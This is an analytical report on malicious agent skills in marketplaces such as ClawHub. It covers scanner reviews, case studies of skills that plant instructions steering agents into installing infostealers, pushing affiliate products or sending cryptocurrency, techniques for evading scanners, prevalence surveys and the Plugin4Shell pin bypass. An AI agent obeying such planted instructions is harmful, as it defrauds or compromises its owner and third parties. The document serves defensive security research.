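OpenClaw built its own reviewer, ClawScan, to look for that kind of risk. An early version was a Codex agent that checked skills against a published list of dangers specific to AI agents. ClawHub's *Ai Security Audit* (2026), an audit page from 10 May, shows, for example, that ClawScan marked a skill for review because it claimed to query a database of threats to OpenClaw but declared no tool or login for reaching one. ClawScan reads a skill's files and metadata without running the skill.

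In June, OpenClaw announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA was helping to screen skills. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, checks for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and behaviour that does not match a skill's stated purpose. ClawScan used these findings, along with those of VirusTotal and a static analyser that searches for dangerous patterns in code and text, to classify each skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector could not block a skill by itself. It produced 173 findings for one skill, which ClawScan still classified as suspicious rather than malicious. That may have been correct, since legitimate tools can be very powerful. Each skill also received a Skill Card listing its publisher, origin, abilities and scan results, as verified by ClawHub.

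*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenClaw and NVIDIA staff, reports suspicious verdicts for more than a third of the 67,453 skills in a snapshot from 31 May. When warnings are this common, users have less reason to avoid any particular skill because of one.

In July, OpenClaw's *Publishing* said only that new releases "may" stay unavailable until the review finished. By late November the rules were stricter, and *Publishing* said that users can't find a new release in search or install it until the checks on that exact package pass. ClawHub doesn't publish the release if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out.

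OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains the results users now see. "Pass" means the audit found nothing above low risk, "Review" means the user should read the findings, "Warn" means there is a serious concern, and "Malicious" means "Do not install." A separate risk level describes how much power the skill has when used as intended. A skill that posts to the owner's accounts could therefore get "Review" and a medium risk level without being malicious. These descriptions imply that people can still install a release marked "Review" or "Warn".

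The set of scanners has also changed. The September version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that checks agent instructions for known vulnerability patterns, and kept VirusTotal as supporting evidence. By late November, VirusTotal was no longer listed. OpenClaw gives no reason, and it may still use VirusTotal internally. If it has stopped, the loss could matter, because VirusTotal had flagged nearly three-quarters of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious in the May snapshot.

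ClawHub now also has rules for publishers' behaviour. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* forbids flooding the marketplace with near-identical skills, inflating download counts and hiding what a skill needs to run, all of which researchers reported during ClawHavoc. Publishers cannot label their skills "official" or "verified". OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes daily checks for abusive publishers, who can be automatically warned and then banned.

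### Three skills with familiar installers

Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks at the time. Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined, so the five cases show what could get through but not how often it happened.

Two of the skills, uploaded by the same publisher on 17 May, posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for following financial markets. Their instructions falsely required the user or agent to complete a setup step on another website, where a command installed an infostealer for Macs. The malware and the server were new, but more than 300 ClawHavoc skills had used the same invented prerequisite.

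ClawHub gave one of these skills a "Pass" and had no verdict for the other. An antivirus engine had no malicious file to recognise, because the malware was on an outside server. But the instruction to fetch it was in the skill's text, which both Code Insight and ClawScan were supposed to read. The "Pass" is the hardest of the five cases to excuse, because this pattern had been public for more than three months. The skill without a verdict may have been waiting for its audit, and under the November rules nobody could have installed it in the meantime.

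The third skill, omnicogg, offered to connect the agent to services such as Reddit and Spotify. Its publisher put the malicious command in a text file and added so much filler that many scanners would skip the file as too large. VirusTotal returned a clean result. Unit 42 gives conflicting accounts of ClawScan's audit, describing it as still in review in mid-May in the text but as an overall pass in a caption. Either way, people could still download the skill.

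The software security company JFrog publicly identified omnicogg in March, but the skill stayed available for about two more months. It used the same server as the earlier campaigns. Daily rescans do not help if the scanner skips the same file every day. A better rule would count a skipped file as a failed check. ClawHub now similarly rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files, which A.I.G cannot read, until Tencent fixes the scanner. Even without a better scanner, a person acting on JFrog's report could have removed omnicogg in March.

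### Two schemes that needed no malware

The other two skills made money for their publishers through routine agent actions, one by having the agent give advice and the other by having it make a payment.

The money-radar skill offered comparisons of banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to begin every task by downloading a product list from an outside website. The list contained about 60 products, each with an affiliate link that the agent had to use. Affiliate links identify the publisher as the source of a new customer and typically earn it a commission. Someone who asked for a cheap way to send money to Singapore would get a recommendation from the publisher's list, presented as their own assistant's advice. The publisher could also change the list after people had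 installed the skill, for example to favour products that paid higher commissions.

The letssendit skill contained instructions for agents to send SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, to a wallet that the skill's operator controlled. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy a new token called SENDIT at its lowest price, before allocating any to the agents. The token would then go on public sale. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for genuine interest and drive up the price, and the operator could sell to them at a profit. Unit 42 explains the scheme's design but does not report how many agents took part, how much they sent or who lost money.

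The harmful part of each skill was an instruction in plain language, and neither skill needed an infostealer. An agent with access to a wallet can make a payment when instructed to, so the operator doesn't have to steal the wallet's keys. An agent that gives financial advice already has its owner's attention. In both cases, the resulting actions would look normal for an agent.

Comparing the skill's purpose with its contents could have caught money-radar. Its SKILL.md mentioned the referral tracking and included an instruction to always use the supplied links, so a reviewer could see the motive. ClawScan and SkillSpector both make this kind of comparison, although OpenClaw announced SkillSpector only after Unit 42's study period. VirusTotal might also have helped, because it uses reputation services for web addresses and the skill's domain had appeared in earlier attacks. Affiliate links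 are common and usually legal, so if the domain had had a clean record, a prominent warning about the commission would have been more reasonable than blocking the skill.

The same comparison is less useful for letssendit. If a listing openly offers to pool money for a token launch, a reviewer may find that the skill does what it promises. ClawHub therefore needs rules about what skills may do, whatever they disclose. Its acceptable-use rules now ban deceptive financial schemes and tools that spend money without clear human approval, and letssendit appears to violate both bans. A scanner or moderator still has to recognise the scheme to apply the rules.

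A spending limit, or an approval prompt for each payment, would be more dependable because it works even when the reviewers miss something. It would not stop an owner who wanted to join the launch and approved the payment, or protect the outside buyers, who never installed the skill.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

### AIR's test skill

In June 2026 the security company AIR published the results of a test it had run on a different marketplace. AIR presented its skill, brand-landingpage, as a way to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection of 156 skills, where it was accepted after a few days. The collection had around 36,000 stars, which made AIR's skill appear trustworthy too. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople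 and designers.

The skill contained no malicious code. For help installing Stitch, it sent the agent to a documentation page through a link on a domain that AIR owned. At first the link led to Google's genuine documentation. AIR tested the skill with scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those used by the skill directory skills.sh, and all of them marked it safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

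Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, compared AIR's report with GitHub's records, including the original submission and its review. The file was still online on 23 September, three months after AIR had explained what it was. Hoppe points out that an honest author could have written the same instructions. Stitch's software tools are new and change often, so it makes sense to tell an agent to trust the current documentation and handle the installation without bothering the user. Only the web address was wrong, and a reviewer would have had to know Google's real one to notice.

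Outsiders have confirmed how the test worked, but not how many people it reached.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A popular collection accepted the skill | Hoppe found the submission and review on GitHub |
| The skill file contained no malicious code | Hoppe read the file |
| Scanners can miss what lies behind a link | The Hacker News reports that others have demonstrated this independently |
| The script reached about 26,000 agents | AIR's count only |
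| Some of those agents belonged to corporate accounts | AIR's statement only |
| AIR could have taken full control of every agent | AIR's statement only |

AIR counted agents by the messages its script sent back. The total could be too high if some people ran the skill more than once and AIR did not remove the duplicates. AIR also had a commercial reason to publicise a large number, because it was launching a managed marketplace for skills and promoted it at the end of the report. The claim of full control is probably too broad, because an attacker could do only what each agent could do, and some agents may have been running in a sandbox or with limited permissions.

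AIR said the skill took less than an hour to prepare, so even a small fraction of 26,000 would be a serious result. Trail of Bits had reached a similar conclusion about scanners three weeks earlier, when it got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. It argued that because a scanner examines a fixed package, an attacker can keep adjusting the package until it passes.

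### The gap between review time and run time

A marketplace reviews a skill before people install it, but the harm happens when an agent uses it, perhaps months later. The Claw Chain file races also exploited a delay between check and use, but it lasted only a fraction of a second. AIR could wait until enough people had installed its skill before changing the page.

Koc and colleagues distinguish between risks in a skill's own files, in the tools it uses, and in what the agent does at run time. None of the three scanners they studied fully observes the agent's run-time behavior. The November audits still focus on what the publisher submits, such as instructions, declared permissions, install steps and included files. OpenClaw does not list the contents of linked pages as something it audits. A skill like AIR's could therefore probably still pass, unless ClawScan or one of the scanners flagged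 the unfamiliar address as suspicious.

Voice assistants had this problem years ago. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 Amazon Alexa skills, which found that after Amazon approved a skill, its developers could use their own servers to change what it did. Such a change can do more damage in an agent skill, because the agent may be able to run commands on its owner's computer.

Real attackers have also changed skills after release. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that the security company Zenity had found attackers who copied existing skills and later added code that stole login details. These attackers changed the skills' files, so a marketplace that reviewed every update would have had another chance to catch the malicious code. By contrast, AIR's file never changed, and money-radar's file stayed the same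 when its publisher edited the product list.

Some of the gap would remain even if a skill contained no links and never changed. How an agent uses a skill also depends on the model, as in Trend Micro's tests, and on the owner's request and the files the agent finds. A reviewer reading the instructions cannot test every situation in which an agent might follow them.

### What the proposed remedies would change

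Fixed versions protect users from harmful updates. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, each ClawHub release creates a permanent record that the publisher cannot alter, so any change needs a new version and, under the November rules, new checks. Users can also pin a skill to their current version so that OpenClaw's update command skips it. Pinning a clean copy would have protected a user from the kind of update that Zenity described, though it also means missing security fixes. Pinning would not have helped against AIR, because the pinned file would have kept sending the agent to the same address.

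A digital signature can show who published a skill and that nobody has altered it since, which makes it harder to impersonate a known publisher or tamper with a download. ClawHub's designers had proposed signing but had not introduced it when Koc and colleagues described the system in June. Even with signing, AIR's skill could have carried a valid signature throughout the test, because AIR was its publisher and the file stayed the same.

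A signature would help only if it also covered the linked page. For instance, the skill could include a hash of the page, and the agent could refuse to continue if the page no longer matched. This would have stopped AIR's swap, but it would also block a legitimate skill whenever someone edited the documentation, even to fix a typo. In practice, it would therefore be simpler to put a copy of the documentation inside the skill.

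ClawHub already has some experience with repeated scanning. A daily rescan can catch a malicious file once an antivirus company learns to recognise it, but it misses changes to a linked web page unless the scanner follows the link. Following links would make AIR's trick riskier for an attacker, although a website can show one page to a scanner and another to an agent. Agents could also follow the new instructions before the next scan. Repeated scanning is therefore useful mainly because it limits how long a bad skill stays available, provided that someone acts on the results.

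Limiting remote instructions addresses AIR's method most directly. The Hacker News notes that Anthropic's documentation already warns about skills that fetch outside material, because the material can change after someone has vetted the skill. A marketplace could require publishers to include all setup instructions in the package, where reviewers can read them. An agent platform could also refuse to follow installation steps from a web page unless the owner approves them.

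The security notice OpenClaw puts around web pages gives part of this protection, but AIR's skill shows how an attacker could weaken it. The skill told the model to treat the documentation page as authoritative, which would conflict with the notice. A rule that the platform enforces itself would be safer because it would not depend on which instruction the model follows.

Such a rule would make some useful skills less convenient, especially those for software that changes every week. It would also have little effect on money-radar, which downloaded a list of products rather than instructions. Many legitimate skills have to fetch current prices or weather forecasts the same way. Listings for these skills could name the outside source and say who controls it and how they earn money. Unit 42 suggests comparing an agent's network connections with the ones a skill documents. This could expose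 a hidden server, but AIR had openly listed its server's address as documentation.

The last chance to stop AIR's skill came when the agent was about to run the downloaded script. A sandbox without network access would have prevented the download, and an approval prompt would have let the user refuse it, but OpenClaw's default settings included neither.

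## How common malicious skills are and how well scanners find them

Researchers who surveyed skill marketplaces between December 2025 and August 2026 estimated that anywhere from about 0.1% to almost half of skills were bad. Their estimates differ mostly because they counted different things. A vulnerable skill has a weakness or risky behavior that could lead to harm, even if its author meant well. A suspicious skill is one that a scanner has flagged. A malicious skill is one whose author built it to do harm. Suppose a skill for adding up invoices downloads a helper program from a website. The skill is vulnerable if its author was careless about the source, suspicious if a scanner flags the download, and malicious only if its author meant the download to do harm.

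These standards can give very different results for the same skills. In the Snyk report *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,984 skills at the start of February, nearly all from ClawHub. They found some kind of issue in 36.8%, which includes skills that merely read web pages written by strangers, and a critical issue in 13.4%. They confirmed 76 skills, or 1.9%, as malicious by hand. Yet the title of Snyk's blog post about the study included "1467 Malicious Payloads", the number of skills with any issue.

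### What each survey counted

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 42,447 skills collected in December 2025 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community sites that list skills stored on GitHub. Removing copies, very short skills, skills not in English and skills whose files had disappeared left 31,132. The researchers' tool searched these for 14 risky patterns and found at least one in 26.1% of them. The paper calls every such pattern a vulnerability because the tool cannot distinguish deliberate malware from careless code or unnecessarily broad access. Even a skill that installs another program without specifying an exact version counts.

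In the same survey, 5.2% of skills had a high-severity pattern, which the paper describes as "strongly suggesting malicious intent". But the tool assigned severity automatically and did not assess the author's reason for using the pattern.

A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, applied a stricter test to 98,380 skills from the same two sites. A search for risky patterns found 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran each one in a container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something that looked harmful, such as contacting an undocumented website. Two reviewers examined these and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The rate probably fell from 5.2% to 0.16% mostly because this study required observed behaviour, since the sites are very unlikely to have become thirty times safer in a month.

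In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched seven marketplaces, including ClawHub, with a tool that looks for attacks spread across several files. It flagged 620 of 150,108 unique skills, and reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious. Nine in ten of the confirmed skills stole data. Many of the other 220 were harmless skills with risky-looking steps, such as running an installer straight from the web. A reviewer often can't judge such a step without the file that the installer downloads, which is not part of the skill.

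Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh, mainly for harmful instructions rather than harmful code. Reviewers read 359 flagged skills and judged 131 malicious. Of these, 49 were openly malicious, some with words such as "stealer" in the title, and the researchers suspect people had uploaded them for testing. The other 82 were concealed attacks. One offered stock analysis but sent every request through a server the attacker controlled.

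The highest figures come from the marketplaces' own scanners. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in March that these scanners had marked 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory.

| Survey | What it counted | Per 10,000 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Alerts from marketplace scanners | 4,680 (ClawHub), 2,300 (skills.sh), 600 (SkillsDirectory) |
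| Liu and colleagues, December | Any risky pattern | 2,610 |
| Liu and colleagues, December | A high-severity pattern | 520 |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Confirmed malicious | 191 |
| Wang and colleagues | Confirmed malicious | 27 |
| Liu and colleagues, January | Confirmed malicious | 16 |
| Etteib and colleagues | Confirmed malicious | 10, of which 6 concealed |

Only the confirmed rates are close to comparable, and ClawHub accounts for part of the difference between them. It supplied 230 of the 400 malicious skills that Wang and colleagues confirmed, a rate of about 61 per 10,000. The other six marketplaces together had about 13 per 10,000, close to the 16 in the January study, which covered two of them. The rates of 61 and 13 are based on totals that include copies, because Wang and colleagues give no breakdown after removing them. Etteib and colleagues also found a higher rate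 on ClawHub than on LobeHub (16 against 8).

Snyk's count of 191 is higher still because its sample came from ClawHub during the ClawHavoc uploads and included skills that the maintainers had already deleted. Even so, it is a far smaller share than the 12% Koi reported the same week. Snyk's team did not have time to review every skill its scanner flagged.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures malicious intent separately from what a skill can do. The survey scanned 6,309 listings from ClawHub and skillsmp.com in July and August, leaving out the most and least popular. Automatic checks rated about one in twenty malicious or suspicious. A quarter would leave the user seriously exposed if something went wrong, and seven in ten had at least one powerful ability, such as running shell commands. Legitimate tools need such abilities too, so they are very weak evidence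 of the author's intent.

### Deleted skills, copies and unresolved cases

Marketplaces delete malicious skills when they find them, so a later survey counts only the ones that remain. In the December survey, Liu and colleagues excluded 7,353 skills, about 17% of those they had collected, because the files were gone. They warn that malicious skills were probably overrepresented among them. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 listed skills that no longer existed at the GitHub address given. They also found 121 listings that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub projects whose names an attacker could have registered again, and they reserved the account names to prevent this.

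Copies inflate the counts of malicious skills. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 deleted malicious skills from ClawHub's public archive, but only 100 were distinct. In the January study, one actor who imitated well-known brands accounted for 54.1% of the confirmed cases. Without that actor, the rate would fall from 16 per 10,000 to about 7. Counting every listing is still a better way to estimate how likely a user is to encounter a malicious skill, but counting only distinct skills gives a better idea of how many kinds of attack a scanner has to recognise.

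Etteib and colleagues report that 83% of their flags were correct, but this excludes 80 security-testing tools and 121 skills on which reviewers could not agree. The reviewers confirmed 36% of the 359 skills they read as malicious. If every disputed skill were malicious, the study's rate of malicious skills would rise from 10 to 19 per 10,000.

The January study leaves a larger uncertainty about how many malicious skills it missed. It re-examined 413 of its 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found about eight missed attacks, which suggests about 80 in the whole group. But 93% contained code that waits for some condition and had not run within the 60 seconds allowed for each test. If most of that code was harmful, the true total would be in the thousands, or up to about 4% of the collection. The 94,093 skills that matched no risky pattern were never tested in the container.

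Pandey and colleagues checked for missed attacks more directly by reading every file in 140 randomly chosen skills that their scanner had labeled benign. They found no threats, but with a sample this small, up to 2.1% of the skills labeled benign (210 per 10,000) could still be malicious, which is well above every confirmed rate in the large surveys. The evidence supports a malicious share of at least roughly 0.1% to 0.3% in broad collections in the first half of 2026, but does not rule out a share as high as a few percent.

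### How scanners judge a skill

Scanners use four main methods, and many products combine them. An example from Wang and colleagues shows how the methods differ. In it, a skill advertised as help with server problems splits a theft across its files, so that no single file reveals it. The instructions have the agent prepare a bundle of diagnostic files, the configuration file copies the owner's cloud login into that bundle, and the script uploads the bundle to an outside address.

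Signature-based antivirus engines compare files with known malware. They rarely flag harmless files, but the server skill would probably pass because it contains no known malware.

**Code analysis** searches for sensitive operations, such as reading a password file or sending data. More advanced versions trace whether data read by one operation is sent by another, which could expose the server skill if the analysis covers all three files. Plain language is much harder to analyse this way. *SkillsMetric* (2026) found that attacks in code set off several of its checks, while attacks that relied on meaning set off few or none. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) tries to close this gap by applying program analysis to a skill's written instructions as well as its code.

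A scanner can use a language model to compare what a skill does with what it claims to be for. This can catch a disguised instruction, but text inside the skill can also mislead the model, and results vary between models. When Wang and colleagues ran their tool with five models, it caught 70% of malicious skills with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but with the Gemini model it also flagged 24% of the harmless ones.

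A scanner can run the skill in a sandbox and record which files the skill opens and which addresses it contacts. This gives the strongest evidence if the skill attacks during the test, but a skill that waits a week or recognises the sandbox can appear harmless.

### What MalSkillBench tested

Until June, researchers had no large public set of malicious skills for comparing scanners. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real marketplaces and 27 from the test files of existing scanners. The team generated the remaining 3,214 with a language model they had altered so that it would not tend to refuse harmful requests.

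The researchers planned the generated skills as a grid of 108 combinations. Nine harmful behaviours, such as stealing passwords, can each be placed in code in four ways, which gives 36. The same nine, plus six that target the agent itself, can be written as instructions in three ways, which gives 45. Attacks split between code and instructions add the other 27. The researchers then had a real coding agent use each skill in a container. They kept a skill only if the system's records showed the expected behaviour or a second model detected it with enough confidence. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed.

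This check is stronger for code than for instructions. An attack in code leaves a trace, such as a connection to a named server. For instructions, Guo and colleagues also counted a skill as verified if the agent noticed the attack and refused, so some of the verified attacks never worked.

The table gives their results for scanners designed or adapted for skills. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags.

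| Scanner | Main method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full | Rules and a language model | 80.5% | 98.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with model | Rules and a language model | 71.4% | 92.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Language model | 84.6% | 86.6% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 56.6% | 84.0% |
| LLM Guard | Language model | 59.1% | 44.6% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | Rules | 78.5% | 35.6% |
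| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 93.2% | 28.7% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, rules only | Rules | 67.3% | 28.7% |
| VirusTotal | Many scanning engines | 99.5% | 21.6% |
| Panguard Skill Auditor | Rules | 76.2% | 18.6% |
| SkillScan | Rules | 70.0% | 14.5% |
| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 28.5% | 8.7% |

Half the skills in the test were malicious, so a scanner that flagged skills at random would have a precision of about 50%. Skill Security Scan's precision was lower. Adding a language model to Cisco's and Sentry's rules greatly raised recall but also produced more false alarms, because legitimate skills also install programs and prompt for passwords.

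Most tools had more trouble detecting attacks written as instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions, and only 35.8% of those that slipped biased or false content into the agent's answers. In the paper's detailed results, Sentry's full scanner caught 97.6% of the attacks written as instructions, so the abstract's claim that the strongest detector "collapses" on such attacks is not supported for that scanner.

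Guo and colleagues also tried eleven tools built for other purposes, such as checking software packages or blocking prompt injection. Several had very high recall only because they flagged nearly everything. One, Attention Tracker, flagged all 4,000 harmless skills.

### Why real attacks make a poor test

The 703 skills from real marketplaces are very similar. Guo and colleagues found that 607 of them relied on a fake prerequisite, the trick used in ClawHavoc, and that two accounts had published 81% of the total. Only twelve tried to change the agent's goals, identity or rules.

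A scanner can therefore score well on real attacks by recognising one technique. VirusTotal's recall was 21.6% on the full benchmark but 87.9% on the 703 real skills. It caught 99.3% of those that delivered malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole passwords or keys directly. Hindsight may also have raised the 87.9% figure, because VirusTotal's engines missed a fake Yahoo Finance skill in early February and security companies have since published the campaign's files and addresses. AI-Infra-Guard's recall fell from 86.6% on the full benchmark to 74.0% on the real skills, which Guo and colleagues attribute to skills so short that the model had little to analyse.

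The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' tool. It reached 95% precision and 92% recall on 200 skills, but the malicious half came from publicly reported attacks on ClawHub. Recall fell by only one percentage point when the researchers switched off the component that looks for hidden or implied operations. They infer that known attacks are fairly obvious, and expect the component to matter more as attackers adapt.

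The reported rate of prompt injection in real skills depends partly on how researchers define it. Guo and colleagues describe it as nearly absent from the 703 skills, yet their example of how prompt injection enters skills is a fake prerequisite. Snyk, which defines it as hidden or deceptive instructions outside a skill's stated purpose, found it in 91% of its 76 confirmed cases.

Generated attacks provide variety but may not resemble what criminals will write. A scanner needs to do well on both generated and real attacks, and even then it has been tested only against attacks that someone has already thought of.

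### Newer detectors

SkillLite (Ou, Deng and colleagues, *SKILLLITE*, 2026), released in September, is meant for organisations that do not want to send private code to an outside AI service. It uses fixed rules to collect a skill's sensitive operations. A small model that can run on a local computer then infers from SKILL.md what the skill is for and what access it should need, and decides whether the operations fit that purpose. On MalSkillBench, SkillLite reached 94.4% precision and 86.9% recall at 27 seconds per skill, while AI-Infra-Guard reached 79.6% precision and 91.1% recall at 97 seconds.

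The comparison somewhat favours SkillLite, because most of the rival tools that use a language model had to run on the small model SkillLite was designed for. MalSkillBench's lead author also co-wrote SkillLite. On the 157 malicious skills from the January study, SkillLite's recall fell to 73.7%, against 87.3% for AI-Infra-Guard, although SkillLite flagged far fewer harmless skills (4.8% against 16.7%). An organisation that worries most about missing an attack might still prefer AI-Infra-Guard, even though it is slower.

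Etteib and colleagues reduce the cost in another way. A small model reads the whole skill, and their program sends only the five passages that drew most of its attention to a larger model for judgement. In their marketplace scan, this method found 109 of the 131 malicious skills, while the same larger model found 81 when it read each skill in full. A dangerous line is apparently easier to judge when it is separated from pages of harmless documentation. But the 131 include only skills that at least one of the two approaches flagged, so the figures leave out any attack that both missed. In a laboratory test with known answers, the method caught 11 of 21 attacks.

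Detectors that learn from examples also perform worse on collections that were not used to train them. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merged 13 public collections and scored detectors on a scale where 1 is perfect, giving equal weight to malicious and harmless skills. The best detector, which learned from the words in each skill, scored 0.932 when training and test skills came from the same collections, but 0.665 on collections not used in training. It still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills in those collections, but it also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. It had probably learned features of particular collections as well as features of attacks. Some labels were also unreliable, since 34 skills were labelled malicious in one collection and harmless in another.

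*LatentTriad* (2026), a November paper on a detector that reads a model's internal activity, partly addresses this problem in its test. The test pairs each of 2,915 malicious skills with a harmless one from the same source, so recognising the source does not help the detector. It also puts related skills in the same set, either training or test. But every source appears in training, so the test does not show how the detector would handle a marketplace absent from its training data.

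### Why good scanners still raise mostly false alarms

MalSkillBench's precision figures do not carry over to a marketplace, because half the skills in the benchmark are malicious and almost none of the skills in a marketplace are. For example, a marketplace with 100,000 skills might contain 300 malicious ones, slightly above the rate that Wang and colleagues confirmed. If the scanners performed as they did on MalSkillBench, the results would be roughly as follows.

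| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | 295 | 23,400 | 1.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 260 | 15,500 | 1.7% |
| SkillLite | 261 | 5,100 | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 65 | 100 | 39% |

A marketplace could therefore mark a quarter of its skills as suspicious even though only a few in a thousand were malicious. VirusTotal's line is probably too favourable, because Guo and colleagues took their harmless skills from ClawHub's most downloaded, which had already passed a screening that included VirusTotal. In Holzbauer and colleagues' March data, VirusTotal marked 36.2% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious. That figure probably includes results from its AI reader as well as its antivirus engines.

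Scanners rarely all flag the same skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five tools on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one tool flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. Requiring full agreement to filter out false alarms would leave very few alerts to read, but it would also discard any attack that even one scanner missed.

The same researchers took 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 reviewer had rated as serious, and compared each skill with the GitHub project it belonged to for context. For example, a skill that runs commands on a server looks less alarming inside a well-documented project for managing servers. After this comparison, 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

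That result shows how much context a scanner misses when it reads a skill alone, but it does not prove that the other 2,872 were safe. The comparison left out ClawHub, where skills have no linked project. An attacker can also write a convincing project around a malicious skill. Two researchers checked a random 20 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all 18 that were still online to be harmless, but a sample that small could easily miss a problem affecting one project in ten. The comparison cost about one US cent per skill, so a marketplace could afford to use it to decide which alerts a person should read first.

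## Plugin and sandbox flaws in coding agents

A marketplace's review protects users only if the code they install is the code the reviewers read. In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed that Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI did not check this. All four are coding agents, which use AI to write and run software on a developer's computer. In July another security company, Pillar Security, had described seven ways around the restrictions in Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor and Google's Antigravity. Large companies with their own security teams make most of these products, so such mistakes are not limited to young volunteer projects like OpenClaw.

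### What pinning a plugin promises

ClawHub stores the packages it offers, but a marketplace for coding agents is often just a catalogue file that lists plugins and where to download them (Digital Matters, *Plugin4Shell*, 2026). The download usually comes from a Git repository that the plugin's author controls. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, saves each version as a commit and identifies it by a 40-character hash calculated from the commit's contents. A branch is a name that points to the newest commit in a line of work, and it moves whenever someone adds another.

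If the catalogue lists a Claude Code plugin only by its repository, users install whatever is on the default branch at that moment. Red Hat (2026) warns that one malicious commit there reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards. The plugin's parts also run outside any sandbox, with all of the user's permissions.

Pinning addresses the first of these problems. Someone reviews a commit and records its hash in the catalogue, and the agent should then install that commit even if the author's branches later change. Different code would have a different hash. GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line tool describes pinned installs as "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves" (a force-push overwrites a repository's history). AIR's earlier test skill did not need to bypass a pin, but Plugin4Shell, the flaw AIR disclosed in September, let an attacker change a pinned plugin.

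### A branch with the name of a commit

According to AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, the agents requested the pinned commit from Git but never checked that they had received it. Because Git allows a branch name to look exactly like a commit hash, an attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could create a branch named after the pinned hash, put different code on it and make it the default branch. Making it the default matters because Git creates a local branch only for the default branch when it clones a repository.

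The hash the agent requested could refer to either the reviewed commit or a branch. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that Git chooses the branch in this situation without warning. The reviewed commit was still in the repository, unchanged, but the agent installed the attacker's code and reported a clean install at the pinned commit.

Gemini CLI had a slightly different flaw. It downloaded the right commit and then switched to it using FETCH_HEAD, Git's temporary label for whatever it has just downloaded. If the attacker had named the default branch FETCH_HEAD, Git switched to that branch instead.

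About one line of code fixes both versions. After switching, the agent looks up the hash of the commit it actually has and stops if it differs from the pinned hash. A similar error caused the file races in OpenClaw's sandbox, but an attack that uses a misleading branch needs no careful timing, since the branch can sit in a repository until somebody installs the plugin.

### Who was exposed

The attacker first needs control of the plugin's repository. A dishonest author already has it, and an outsider could steal a maintainer's account or take over a repository that has changed owners. Takeovers are realistic. Holzbauer and colleagues found marketplace listings that pointed to abandoned GitHub projects, and by AIR Security's own count, hijacked repositories had affected 925 skills and 134,000 agents.

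AIR calls the attack "zero-click", meaning that the victim does nothing. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, adds that this requires automatic updates to be on. Otherwise, the user must install or update the plugin. According to GitHub, Copilot's command-line tool automatically updates plugins from its built-in marketplace when a session starts in a trusted folder. For other marketplaces, the user or their employer has to turn on automatic updates, and a setting inside a stranger's repository cannot turn them on.

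AIR notes that a marketplace could block the hash-named branch by accepting only hosts that refuse such names, which in effect means GitHub. Plugins hosted on GitHub should therefore already have been safe from this version of the attack, though not from the Gemini CLI version. For the other three products, the number of people with a pinned plugin from a host other than GitHub is probably much smaller than the millions of affected agents in AIR's headline.

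AIR argues that no marketplace can fully close the gap, because the agent interprets the pin. That is true for catalogues that point to other people's repositories. But GitHub's format also lets a marketplace keep a plugin's files in its own repository, so the plugin's author has no separate repository in which to create a misleading branch. The marketplace would then have to copy in and review every update, which is more work than recording a hash.

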